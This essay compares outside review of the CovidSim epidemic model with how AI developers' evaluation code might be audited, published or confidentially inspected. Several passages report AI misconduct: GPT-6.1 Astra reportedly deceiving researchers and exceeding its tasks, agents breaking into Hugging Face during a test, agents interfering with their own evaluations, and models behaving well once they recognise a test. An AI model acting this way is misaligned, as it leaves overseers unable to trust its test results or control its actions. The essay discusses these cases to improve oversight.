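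Meanwhile, the best score on Pro had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the benchmark was sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Some of these probably had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks.

The difference between 200 and 249 also matters for anyone planning an audit, because it shows that careful reviewers with the same material can disagree about dozens of cases. Nobody disputes that METR's code contained a penalty, but whether a bug report is too vague to be fair is partly a matter of opinion. OpenAI handled this by publishing both counts and describing how it reached them.

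OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audited, which might make it quicker to question a test once its scores stop improving. But it published worked examples from Verified that anyone can compare with the public tasks, and in the second audit it reversed its own advice. It also explained that the errors matter beyond marketing because it uses such results in decisions about deployment and safety.

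### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 was a public forecast by an independent group, not evidence that a developer offered to justify releasing a model. It is relevant here because outsiders reviewed its forecasting code in detail and its authors responded.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, published AI 2027 in April 2025. The main text is a story about AI systems that take over AI research within a few years. It drew on a timelines model, built mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, that simulated many possible futures to estimate when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best engineers faster and more cheaply.

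The model had two methods. One extrapolated METR's time horizon until it reached the length that the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, then added time for the gaps between that test and real engineering work. Both relied on the forecasters' judgement for many inputs, and the first depended heavily on the shape of the extrapolated curve.

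In the exponential version of the forecast, each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the last. In the superexponential version, each takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

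A curve like this also makes the starting point surprisingly unimportant. Take a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

| Horizon at the start | Exponential growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

Assuming today's AI is 60 times less capable delays the exponential forecast by more than two years and the superexponential one by about eight months. A forecast that appears to be based on METR's measurements can therefore depend mostly on the assumed 10%.

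A respectable argument supports some acceleration. An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, so growth has to speed up at some point if AI is ever to get there. The January note for METR accepts this argument but adds that there is little data on how fast the acceleration would be. The argument supports a curve that eventually bends upwards, but it doesn't show that the bend has begun or that 10% is the right amount.

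In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal mainly objected that the superexponential curve was built to reach infinite ability on a particular date and had little empirical support. titotal also read the code and found places where it did not match the published description of the model. Even if the code runs perfectly, such mismatches mean that readers who judge the assumptions in the write-up are judging a different model from the one that produced the dates. CovidSim had a similar problem with university closures, which Report 9 described but an input file left out.

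Lifland read the critique before publication and agreed to make changes in response, but he and titotal still disagreed about how much the model was worth. titotal objected most strongly to people basing decisions about their own lives on it. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defended its use. It argued that people have to choose careers and policies now, and that someone who ignores every imperfect forecast is still betting on a particular future, usually one in which little changes soon.

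The reply is right that doing nothing is also a choice, and Ferguson had defended the haste of Report 9 in a similar way. But this argument justifies using a flawed model only if it is better than the alternatives, such as a simple extrapolation with wide margins. It does not justify leaving known errors in place or presenting a date with more confidence than the model supports. titotal's objections to the curve and the code would still apply even if the forecast were the best available.

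### Two reviews by pseudonymous critics

Denim and titotal both wrote under pseudonyms, worked from public code and were scathing about what they found, but the exchange over AI 2027 was far more productive. Denim demanded mass retractions, which gave the Imperial team little reason to negotiate. titotal criticised specific equations and showed their consequences. Lifland could correct misunderstandings before they spread and concede points without first having to defend himself in the newspapers.

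Circumstances explain part of the contrast. Imperial's programmers were answering critics in the middle of an epidemic, about a policy that had closed much of the country. AI 2027 was a forecast meant to start a discussion, and no government had imposed a lockdown because of it. An AI developer whose evaluation code is criticized in the week of a major release would be in a position closer to Imperial's.

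Denim had access only to a reworked version of CovidSim, whereas titotal could compare the write-up with the code of the model it described. When the AI Futures Project changed its model, readers could tell the old version from the new one.

The project replaced the timelines model in December 2025. The new AI Futures Model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old model had. The project attributed this mostly to a revised assumption rather than a bug fix: it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. A METR researcher published a simplified version of the new model in February 2026, which gives outsiders a second implementation to compare it with.

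The shape of the curve is still the weak point. In the new model, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to the January note for METR, changing this number can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

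## Influence: when a defect would change the decision

A defect matters to a decision if the decision-makers relied on the affected result and correcting the defect would move that result across their threshold. A reviewer therefore has to find out whether they used the result and how close it was to the threshold. Even a small error can change the decision if the result was close.

Wooldridge wrote in Communications of the ACM that only formal inquiries could show what role CovidSim had played in the British lockdown. The public inquiry chaired by Heather Hallett published its Module 2 report, on the government's decisions, in November 2025.

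### What the government knew before Report 9

UK officials and government modellers had already put possible deaths at about half a million before 16 March 2020. Katharine Hammond, a senior Cabinet Office official, set out the reasonable worst case, a deliberately pessimistic planning scenario, in a 28 February briefing that is now in the UK COVID-19 Inquiry's evidence. In that scenario, about 80% of the population would catch the virus and up to 1% of them would die, or about half a million people. On 2 March, the government's committee of epidemic modellers warned of more than 500,000 deaths, as Grey and MacAskill reported for Reuters.

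These early warnings contained little about hospitals. According to Hammond's briefing, nobody had yet modelled the extra deaths from an overloaded health service, and on 2 March COBR, the government's emergency committee, heard that work on bed numbers was still under way. Report 9 helped fill this gap by projecting that even with the best mitigation, patients would need at least eight times the available critical care beds.

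Other people had reached similar conclusions by then. In early March, modelling teams at Imperial and at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine separately estimated that the planned measures could still lead to about 250,000 deaths. Channel 4 News' *UK government was advised to have lockdown two weeks earlier* (2020) describes a leaked paper of 9 March in which Steven Riley, another Imperial professor, urged the government to replace mitigation with intense controls such as a lockdown. On 13 March, officials and advisers in Downing Street worked on a whiteboard, shown in the BBC's *Dominic Cummings*, on which someone had written that the current plan meant 4,000 people a day dying at the peak.

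New data made the problem more urgent. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says that by 13 March it was clear that the true number of cases was several times higher than previous estimates. If it was four times higher and cases were doubling every four days, the epidemic was eight days further along than advisers had thought. Much of Europe was already closing down.

On 15 March Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, told Boris Johnson in a message that the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, now supported doing whatever was needed to stop the health service collapsing. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes the message. On 16 March Imperial published Report 9, and the government advised people to isolate when ill, quarantine their households and keep their distance from others.

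### Was Report 9 decisive?

Wooldridge thought the government had changed course "more or less overnight", partly because of Report 9, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. He called the report one of the most influential scientific papers of the century. The government's web page describes the report as modelling that had informed policy "in recent weeks", which suggests that officials had used the results before the public saw them.

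Critics of the lockdown also give Imperial a central role. An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) accepted that the government had received alarming advice by mid-March, but traced it to Imperial's models. This has some merit, because several of the earlier warnings had links to Imperial too. Riley worked there, and Ferguson had helped to found the committee behind the warning of 2 March. On 5 March SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, considered three papers on timing, including one by Imperial College (2020) on when to trigger public health measures.

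The other view is that Report 9 confirmed what advisers already believed. SAGE considered the report (Imperial College, 2020) on 16 March, and the government's archive lists it as one of four papers that informed the modelling committee's consensus view. Another of the four, Imperial College's *Low critical care capacity and high severity of COVID-19* (2020), argued that Britain had so few critical care beds that successfully "flattening the curve" would differ little in practice from continuing to contain the virus.

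The committees also looked for agreement between research groups. Ferguson complained to the UK COVID-19 Inquiry that this had caused delays. On 11 February, his group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die, but the modelling committee did not include such estimates in a consensus statement until after 1 March. Seeking agreement slowed the advice in an emergency, but it also made the advice less vulnerable to a bug in any one program.

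In her statement on publishing the findings, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett said that by mid-March the UK's governments had received "clear and compelling advice" that the loss of life would be unacceptable. She concluded that they "had no choice by then", but only because they had wasted February. Neither her statement nor the Inquiry's summary mentions Report 9 or CovidSim.

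The dates fit the second view better. Without Report 9, ministers would still have had the other modellers' estimates, the new case numbers and the news from Italy. Report 9 probably helped settle the remaining doubts, and its publication gave the public a reason for a policy the government was already adopting. It may have brought the lockdown forward by a few days, which would have mattered a great deal, but the Inquiry's findings don't show that it did.

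### Could a bug have changed the advice?

Suppose ministers had relied on Report 9 alone. The main question was whether hospitals could cope under mitigation, and the answer was no, because peak demand for beds would be at least eight times capacity. A defect would have had to inflate that demand at least eightfold to reverse the answer. A change of about 5%, the typical difference between the published figures and the later reruns, would have made "eight times" 7.6 or 8.4. The seed bug mostly shifted the epidemic by some days without changing its size.

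The choice between versions of suppression was closer. With all four measures and the loosest trigger, Report 9 projected a peak of 4,900 beds, against a surge capacity of about 5,000. Adding 5% raises the peak to 5,145, which exceeds that capacity. So a 5% error, though too small to make mitigation viable, could have changed which trigger looked safe. The practical consequence would have been modest, since a government could start the measures a little earlier.

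School closures fall between these cases. Suppression without closing schools and universities needed at least 9,700 beds, about twice the surge capacity, while adding the closures brought demand below that capacity. A correction would have had to cut the 9,700 by nearly half to make the closures look unnecessary, and nobody has found a defect with that large an effect. But simple arithmetic can't confirm that the closures were needed, so an auditor with limited time in March 2020 should have started with the code for schools.

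The largest known error in Report 9 was in its values for R0, which were probably too low. Higher values would have made the case for strong measures more urgent.

A more serious objection to the lockdown is that people might have stayed at home without one. If they had, a legal order would have prevented fewer deaths than Report 9 suggests, because the report compared its policies with an epidemic in which nobody changed their behaviour spontaneously. The UnHerd article cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier ones, in which lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average. An average across countries that acted at different times is weak evidence about Britain in March 2020, when cases were doubling every four days. Still, this dispute could in principle change the verdict on a compulsory lockdown, and fixing bugs in the code would not settle it.

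The Inquiry had the same difficulty with a model it had chosen itself. Its executive summary said modelling had "established" that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which monitors how public bodies use statistics, objected. Ben Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established" was too definitive. He also said the paper behind the figure had not made clear how it dealt with the voluntary restrictions in the week before lockdown.

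Connah argued that the finding rested on all the evidence, not on one model. That is a fair defence under the decision test. If the true figure were half as large, an earlier lockdown would still have saved more than 11,000 lives, and the Inquiry would presumably have reached the same conclusion. The Inquiry could not have reached it if the effect were close to zero, as the UnHerd article implies.

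### Scores and judgement at OpenAI

OpenAI uses a good deal of judgement in applying the levels in its Preparedness Framework, even though they sound like fixed thresholds. Once one model has reached a level, its successors tend to start there. In the GPT-5.4 card, for example, OpenAI wrote that it was "continuing to treat" the model as High capability in biology, as it had treated the previous model.

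This makes some defects less important than they look. For example, missing seven of Astra's refusals would have put its adjusted score for tacit knowledge below the indicative threshold. But Astra would still have exceeded the thresholds on two other biology tests, and OpenAI was already applying the High safeguards to earlier models, so it would very probably have applied them to Astra anyway.

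Low scores need more care because OpenAI describes its capability evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score is good evidence that a model can do something, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't. OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that GPT-5.4 Thinking had no "plausible chance" of reaching High for AI self-improvement. A defect that lowered scores would do the most damage here, because the company was relying on low scores to leave safeguards off.

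OpenAI uses some tests only as an alarm. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took a broadly representative set of users' conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and estimated how often these replies were deceptive or broke OpenAI's rules. A substantial worsening would have led OpenAI to investigate and take a more cautious view, but no particular score would have automatically blocked the release.

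The clearest recent case of test results stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October 2026. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) attributes a similar account to The New York Times. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) draws on a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which makes such failings more dangerous.

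These are faults of conduct, but the Preparedness Framework's three categories cover capabilities. Someone at OpenAI had to decide what counts as deception and how much of it is too much. If a grader labelled honest mistakes as lies, the measured rate of deception would be too high, and the company might have shelved a model that met its standards. A grader that missed subtle lies would have made the model look better than it was, so correcting the grader would only have strengthened the case for shelving the model.

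"Didn't quite" suggests a near miss, and small errors matter most in near misses. But a few alarming transcripts may have persuaded OpenAI's staff, in which case a moderate error in the grader would not have changed their decision. To apply the decision test, an outsider would need to know the bar, the model's results and how much weight the staff gave each result.

### A score of 44 with a threshold of 50

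Small errors can easily reverse a close result. In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 100 hacking tasks and will add safeguards if it completes at least 50. The model completes 44, so the developer releases it without the safeguards.

An auditor then checks a sample of the attempts by hand and estimates that the grader wrongly fails 8% of true successes. Correcting for this raises the 44 recorded successes to 44/0.92, or 47.8. The auditor also finds that 10 of the failed tasks were broken, so no model could have completed them. Without those tasks, the success rate is 47.8 out of 90, or 53%, and the developer should have added the safeguards.

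Neither error alone would have reversed the finding. Correcting only the grader gives 47.8%, and removing only the broken tasks gives 44 out of 90, or 48.9%. A reviewer who considered the defects one at a time could truthfully have called each immaterial. Both error rates are also modest by current standards, given that OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

The auditor can work out in advance which scores could lead to the wrong decision. A model needs 45 true successes to reach 50% of the 90 sound tasks, and the faulty grader would record about 41.4 of them. Correcting the two errors would therefore reverse the decision for any measured score from 42 to 49. A model that scored 15 would rise only to 18%, so its developer could fix the code without reconsidering the release.

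An audit should look for errors that lower the score as well as errors that raise it. Suppose the grader also passed 6% of the true failures on the sound tasks. The real number of successes would then be 44.9 and the rate 49.9%, just below the threshold again. An auditor who stopped after finding the first two faults would have reported the wrong answer with more confidence than the developer.

Chance also makes the score less certain. Even with perfect tasks and a perfect grader, a model with a true success rate of 50% would score 44 or lower about 14% of the time. The developer's mistake was to treat 44 as clearly different from 50. It could have set a lower threshold for action, say 40, to allow for errors it had not yet found. That would have caught the model in the example, but it would also have led the developer to add safeguards to some models that didn't need them.

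### The costs of a false alarm and a false reassurance

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. If wrongly releasing a model does nine times as much harm as wrongly holding it back, holding it back is the better choice whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10%, even if it is more likely to be safe. In general, holding back is better when the probability of danger exceeds C/(C + L), where C is the harm from wrongly holding a model back and L is the harm from wrongly releasing it.

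In March 2020 a false alarm would have led to an unnecessary lockdown, and a false reassurance to deaths and overwhelmed hospitals. Hallett upheld the decision to lock down but still listed severe harms from it: it damaged the economy, interrupted children's lives, delayed the diagnosis of other illnesses, widened inequalities and harmed people's mental health. Either mistake would have hurt the public, and to some extent the same people. The Inquiry found that vulnerable and disadvantaged groups suffered most from both the virus and the restrictions.

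The two mistakes also differed in how quickly the government could correct them. With cases doubling every four days, a week of waiting more than triples the number of infections. A government that restricts contacts too early can watch the case numbers and ease the restrictions. Hallett similarly said that introducing the milder measures of 16 March sooner would have left time to find out whether they worked. The argument has limits, since a child doesn't get back a lost term at school, but it supports acting on a model that might be somewhat wrong.

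With an AI release, a false alarm and a false reassurance harm different people. After a false alarm, the developer loses sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, and its customers wait longer for a better product. Some customers would have used that product to protect others, for example by finding security flaws before criminals do. After a false reassurance, the model can harm people who have never used it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. The developer may later face lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but it is unlikely to bear all the losses from a serious attack. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't undo harm already done. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies.

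The developer also usually controls the evaluation code, and it has more reason to check some results than others. GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5 Thinking on tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI's researchers then inspected samples by hand and concluded that much of the decline in two groups of tests probably came from mismatches between the monitor and the graders. The company published the poor results with this explanation and said it would leave those tests out of future system cards until it had improved them.

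The explanation may well be right, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. But in the same set of tests, the model did better on impossible tasks, and OpenAI doesn't describe inspecting that result in a similar way. If developers look for grader errors mainly when a score disappoints them, they will tend to correct the errors that make their models look dangerous and keep the ones that make them look safe. Even an honest team would produce this bias by spending its limited time on results that surprised it.

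## Access: public release compared with confidential inspection

If developers check the results that disappoint them most carefully, other people have to check the rest, and they need access to the code to do so. Imperial gave outsiders access to CovidSim by publishing its code. An AI developer could also publish its evaluation code, or it could let a few experts inspect the code in confidence.

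### The case for publishing

When CovidSim came out, John Carmack wrote in tweets, which users reproduced in *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, that he was "a strong proponent of public code for models that may influence policy". He also noted that Imperial had published a "release" and not a "live" depot, where programmers record each change as they make it. A complete history of changes would have shown reviewers when the safeguard on CovidSim's random seeds disappeared, which the developers had to work out afterwards.

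Tim Hill of the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, argued that people outside government had to be able to review CovidSim's code, data and results, because simulations are especially hard to check against real events. Anyone can check a weather forecast against the next day's weather, but CovidSim simulated many policies and Britain could adopt only one. If a government acts on a projection of 510,000 deaths and far fewer people die, the death toll doesn't show whether the projection was right. Similarly, an AI developer that shelves a model because of alarming test results never finds out whether the model would have done any harm.

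Michael Wooldridge argued in Communications of the ACM that Britain could have avoided many of the criticisms by building a national pandemic model in advance and testing it openly. The British Computer Society, a professional body, wanted professional engineering standards for any scientific code behind a policy, although it saw "no credible evidence" of major problems in Imperial's code, according to Times Higher Education's *Pandemic response shines spotlight on coding in science* (2020). Bill Mitchell, the society's policy director, expected scientists to write better code once they knew that others would read it, which would make publication useful even if no reader found a mistake.

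### What publication achieved for CovidSim

Imperial released the reworked program in April 2020 with regression tests and sample settings. It soon added the settings and scripts for Report 9 (Ferguson, 2023, *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*). The later reruns and the study of CovidSim's 19 most important inputs relied on the released program. Imperial College London said the clean-up also let it make changes more quickly and reliably. In May 2020 the team added care homes, which the model behind Report 9 had not represented separately.

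Publication may not have led to the most famous bug fix. Hill dates the release to 22 April and writes that three days later the team fixed a bug that an outside group had found. But Rob (2020), in *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, dates the earliest recorded change to 22 April and the public release to 27 April. If Hill is right about the fix and Rob about the release, the developers fixed this bug, probably the seed fault in issue 116, two days before the public could read the code.

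The Edinburgh researchers who reported the seed fault seem to have had early access to the code. They belonged to a national volunteer effort whose computer experts made Imperial's code available to researchers across the country, according to the University of Edinburgh (2020). Invited reviewers therefore probably found the defect that critics cited most often. Persistent public criticism later led the developers to remove the races between threads.

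Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will review it. On 6 May, the day Denim's review appeared, the software engineer Derek Jones (2020) asked the same mailing list to help find experts who could examine CovidSim. He had "not had much luck in drumming up reviewers" for models that Imperial had published earlier. CovidSim soon attracted many readers, but few programs are linked to something as prominent as a lockdown. METR's public code contained its mistaken penalty for most of a year.

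### A late release of a different version

If CovidSim became public on 27 April, its release came six weeks after Report 9 and five weeks after the government announced the lockdown, too late for anything readers found to affect that decision. Hill counts ten weeks between Ferguson's tweet about the undocumented code and the successful rerun. Hill argues that in that time the public lost trust, the dispute distracted the team, and officials did not know whether they could rely on the figures.

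Ferguson had explained in March, in tweets quoted by EPCC, that other people would need "multiple days training" to use the program and that his team had no time to provide it. This is a good reason not to help others run the code during an emergency, but a weaker reason to keep the code private, because the team could have posted it with a warning that they would not answer questions.

Releasing the untidy original code might also have brought ridicule. EPCC recalls that in 2007 NASA published the program behind its record of global surface temperatures, after climate bloggers demanded it. Critics called the code poorly organised, incomplete and full of bugs, and some accused NASA of publishing something other than the real program. Volunteers later rewrote it to make it clearer. Imperial rewrote CovidSim before publishing it, which made the code somewhat tidier, but this time critics were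 correct that they had not seen the real program.

A reader responding to Rice and colleagues in the *BMJ* reported that Imperial had supplied the original code on 9 July 2020, nearly four months after Report 9, following a freedom of information request and an internal review. According to the accompanying instructions, the code would reproduce the report exactly only on a 32-core Windows machine with a supplied network file. Users also needed a licence for the commercial population map.

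These conditions help explain why researchers could later reproduce Report 9 exactly on Azure but not on a Linux machine. They also suggest that the exact match depended on loading a saved network. Critics could have learned this in March from a short text file, even without the code.

The reader also asked why the Edinburgh group had not used the original program. The group replied that it could have requested the program but would have reached the same conclusions. It thought Eglen's check had established that the two versions were equivalent. The check was weaker evidence than that, because Eglen never ran the old program. The group also cited wider tests, but the people rewriting CovidSim had run those themselves.

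### How the findings became ammunition

On 17 May the Sunday Telegraph published Boland and Zolfagharifard (2020), *Modelling behind lockdown was an unreliable buggy mess, claim experts*. David Richards, co-founder of the data company WANdisco, told the paper that his firm would fire anyone who developed code like Imperial's. In a column on the same page, he and a colleague argued that the model could become the most devastating software mistake in history, in economic costs and lives lost.

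The column confused the two versions of the program. It criticized a 15,000-line file that the engineers had split up before the release, and said the model appeared to be based on Fortran, although the program was in C. Carmack had mentioned both the long file and some Fortran-like functions when describing the code before the clean-up. The newspaper added that scientific teams had found the results impossible to replicate, and Eglen issued his certificate twelve days later.

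Imperial's spokesman said that the government had never relied on a single model, and rejected "partisan reviews" by ideologically motivated commentators. Some of the reviews were partisan, but the race conditions between threads were real, whatever the reviewers' politics. Imperial's answer would have been stronger if it had separated the correct complaints from the wrong ones.

The same page also covered a much more important scientific question, which was how deadly the virus was. Sunetra Gupta, an Oxford epidemiologist, argued that it might kill as few as 0.01% of the people it infected, while Imperial had assumed 0.9%. At that lower rate, infecting everyone in Britain would cause fewer than 7,000 deaths, a toll the country had already passed in April. Researchers could test Gupta's claim with data on deaths, but not by reading CovidSim's code.

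Wooldridge wrote that software quality had become "a political weapon" and quoted the MP David Davis's complaint about "secret and potentially flawed calculations". Davis was objecting partly to secrecy, and Wooldridge thought Imperial's apparent reluctance to release the original code had encouraged conspiracy theories, so it is hard to blame the political fight on publication alone. If Imperial had published the program before the pandemic, critics could have found the same untidy code, but the developers would have had time to answer them.

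The scientists who reran the model had similar trouble with the press. Newspapers used the Edinburgh finding about school closures to attack the government's restrictions. Rice and colleagues said they had told every interviewer they did not advocate any policy, and found it "chastening" that no newspaper had printed this.

One user of the programmers' forum feared that such hostility would teach people not to publish code unless forced to. Another replied that academics were used to harsh criticism. AI developers are freer than Imperial to withhold their code, because British universities have to answer freedom of information requests and private AI companies generally don't.

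### What AI developers have reason to withhold

Publishing CovidSim did not make it less useful, but publishing an evaluation task can ruin it, because later models may learn the answer in training. Memorised answers raise the score on a test of dangerous abilities and can cause a false alarm. If the test is of conduct, a model that has read about the scenario may recognise it as a test and behave well, which can make the model seem safer than it is.

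Test authors can add a unique string of characters to each published file so that developers can recognise it and leave the file out of the training data. This works only if developers filter for the string, and it fails when someone copies a task without the string.

Some tasks are dangerous to publish. The answer key to OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge in biology would collect the laboratory know-how that the company thinks novices lack. Test records can be even more dangerous. If OpenAI had published the full logs of its test on Chrome's V8 software before anyone fixed the two new flaws that Astra found, it would have given criminals working attacks.

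Other material is private or commercially valuable. OpenAI's test of AI self-improvement uses bugs from its own research, so publishing the tasks could reveal how the company builds its models. Its safety check for GPT-5.4 Thinking used real conversations, which may contain things users wouldn't want strangers to read.

The model under test usually runs on the company's own systems, so outsiders could not repeat the test with the published evaluation code alone. The version on sale may have safeguards that block the test questions. In 2026, AI agents also interfered with their own evaluations, which an epidemic model cannot do, so reviewers need records that the model could not have altered.

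### What they could publish safely

After Imperial replaced CovidSim's commercial population map with an open one, anyone could run the program. AI developers could similarly replace the particular tasks and replies that pose most of the danger and share the surrounding software, which is much safer to release.

| Part of an evaluation | Usually safe to publish | What may have to stay private |
|---|---|---|
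| Statistical analysis | The code, and the result of each task under a number in place of its text | Very little |
| Harness | The main program, its settings, and the limits on time and steps | Connections to internal systems, and cues that could help a model recognise the test |
| Grader | The marking rules, and the error rate on a sample checked by hand | Answer keys, and rules that a developer could train a model to exploit |
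| Tasks | Their number and format, a redacted example, and harmless synthetic tasks | Unused questions and hazardous details |
| Replies | The number of successes, failures and refusals | Dangerous instructions, working attacks and personal data |

For Astra's tacit knowledge test, OpenAI could publish a numbered list that marks each of the 60 replies as correct, wrong or a refusal. Anyone could then recalculate the plain and adjusted scores. The list wouldn't reveal anything about biology, but someone would still have to read the replies to check whether the 16 refusals really were refusals.

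Synthetic tasks can test the software that sorts a model's replies. Suppose a developer publishes its harness and grader with ten questions about baking bread. An outsider feeds in four correct answers, three wrong ones and three refusals. The plain score should be 40%, and an adjusted score that counts refusals as successes should be 70%. If the program reports an adjusted score of 60%, it may have missed a refusal. This method can expose a faulty grader, but it can't reveal errors in the answer key for a private set of questions such as FrontierMath.

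Developers have not always published even the details that are safe to release. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the chemical and biological tests in three spring 2025 model reports with a checklist of 23 criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, but no report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and fully describing how the testers had drawn out the model's abilities.

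In one of their examples, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated the format in its report, so an informed reader could suspect from that short description alone, without seeing the questions, that the easier version had failed to show a difference between the models.

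The Claude Opus 4 report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons so briefly that readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall or planning. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one example from such a set, with the dangerous details removed. Their checklist also allows a statement from a third party in place of details that a developer withholds for security reasons. Such a statement is useful only if the third party has seen the material.

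### The case for confidential inspection

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts check developers' safety and security claims, using "deep, secure access to non-public information". They argue that publishing information isn't enough, because many details should remain confidential and take expertise to interpret. They also don't trust companies to check their own work. They see no reason why AI developers couldn't share confidential information with auditors, since companies already share it with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers.

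Under their proposal, part of an audit team might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The whole team would then report its conclusions. The proposal's summary lists model internals, training processes, the use of computing power, governance records and staff interviews among the things auditors might need. The list doesn't include evaluation code, but an auditor could hardly verify a claim about test results without it.

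Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. They describe the lowest as the best current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second level, which the authors want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the authors say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

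Confidential inspection can also happen earlier than public release. A developer is unlikely to publish its evaluation code weeks before it announces a model, but an inspector could read the code then, while the company can still delay the model's release. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed some of the problems this testing revealed before the models came out. The history of issue 116 also supports giving invited reviewers early access, although the Edinburgh group had that access only after the decision about lockdown.

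### Who chooses the inspector?

A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. The auditor also knows that it may lose the next contract, or access to the next model, if its report is harsh. Anyone could review CovidSim after its release, including people Imperial would never have invited. Denim's review was often wrong, but Imperial could not prevent it or negotiate its wording.

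Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and for research into other ways of paying auditors. A separate body, like the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, would supervise the auditors.

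Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees as well as audit fees. This history supports the proposal for supervision, but it also shows that inspection can fail badly when the inspected company pays for it, even in a profession with long-established standards. AI auditing has few standards so far. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the system they recommend.

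Academic reviewers aren't always fully independent. Graeme Ackland told a *BMJ* reader that two of his co-authors belonged to a group that had been "heavily involved" in rewriting CovidSim, so the Edinburgh rerun was partly a test of their group's own work. But other people could repeat the rerun because the program was public. An inspector's independence matters much more when the inspection is confidential, because the public can't repeat it.

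Limits on publication make this worse. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually grant private access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Under the proposal, the public could receive a redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full version. A company that can remove dangerous details may be tempted to remove embarrassing ones too. An auditor should therefore have the right to publish its overall verdict, say which parts of the code it could not see, and explain why anything is missing.

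Commercial pressure gives AI developers a stronger motive to limit an inspection than Imperial had. Imperial's scientists had reputations and research funding to protect, but they were not going to sell CovidSim to millions of customers. Brundage and colleagues also warn that if only some companies submit to audits, the careful ones will bear costs that their rivals avoid. This is a good argument for making inspection compulsory, at least for the most capable models.

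### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU's code of practice, California's main AI safety law, and the publicly known parts of the American voluntary framework do not require developers to publish their evaluation code. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to giving outsiders access to it. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a report on their risk assessments, including evaluation results, normally before release. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators unless, for example, they cannot find qualified ones.

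The European code says evaluations should be reproducible, and it lists giving evaluation code securely to the AI Office as one possible form of evidence. A company can offer other evidence instead, so the European code allows for confidential inspection of evaluation code but does not guarantee it. The public may see only a summary of the report, without sensitive details.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not require an independent audit or access to evaluation code.

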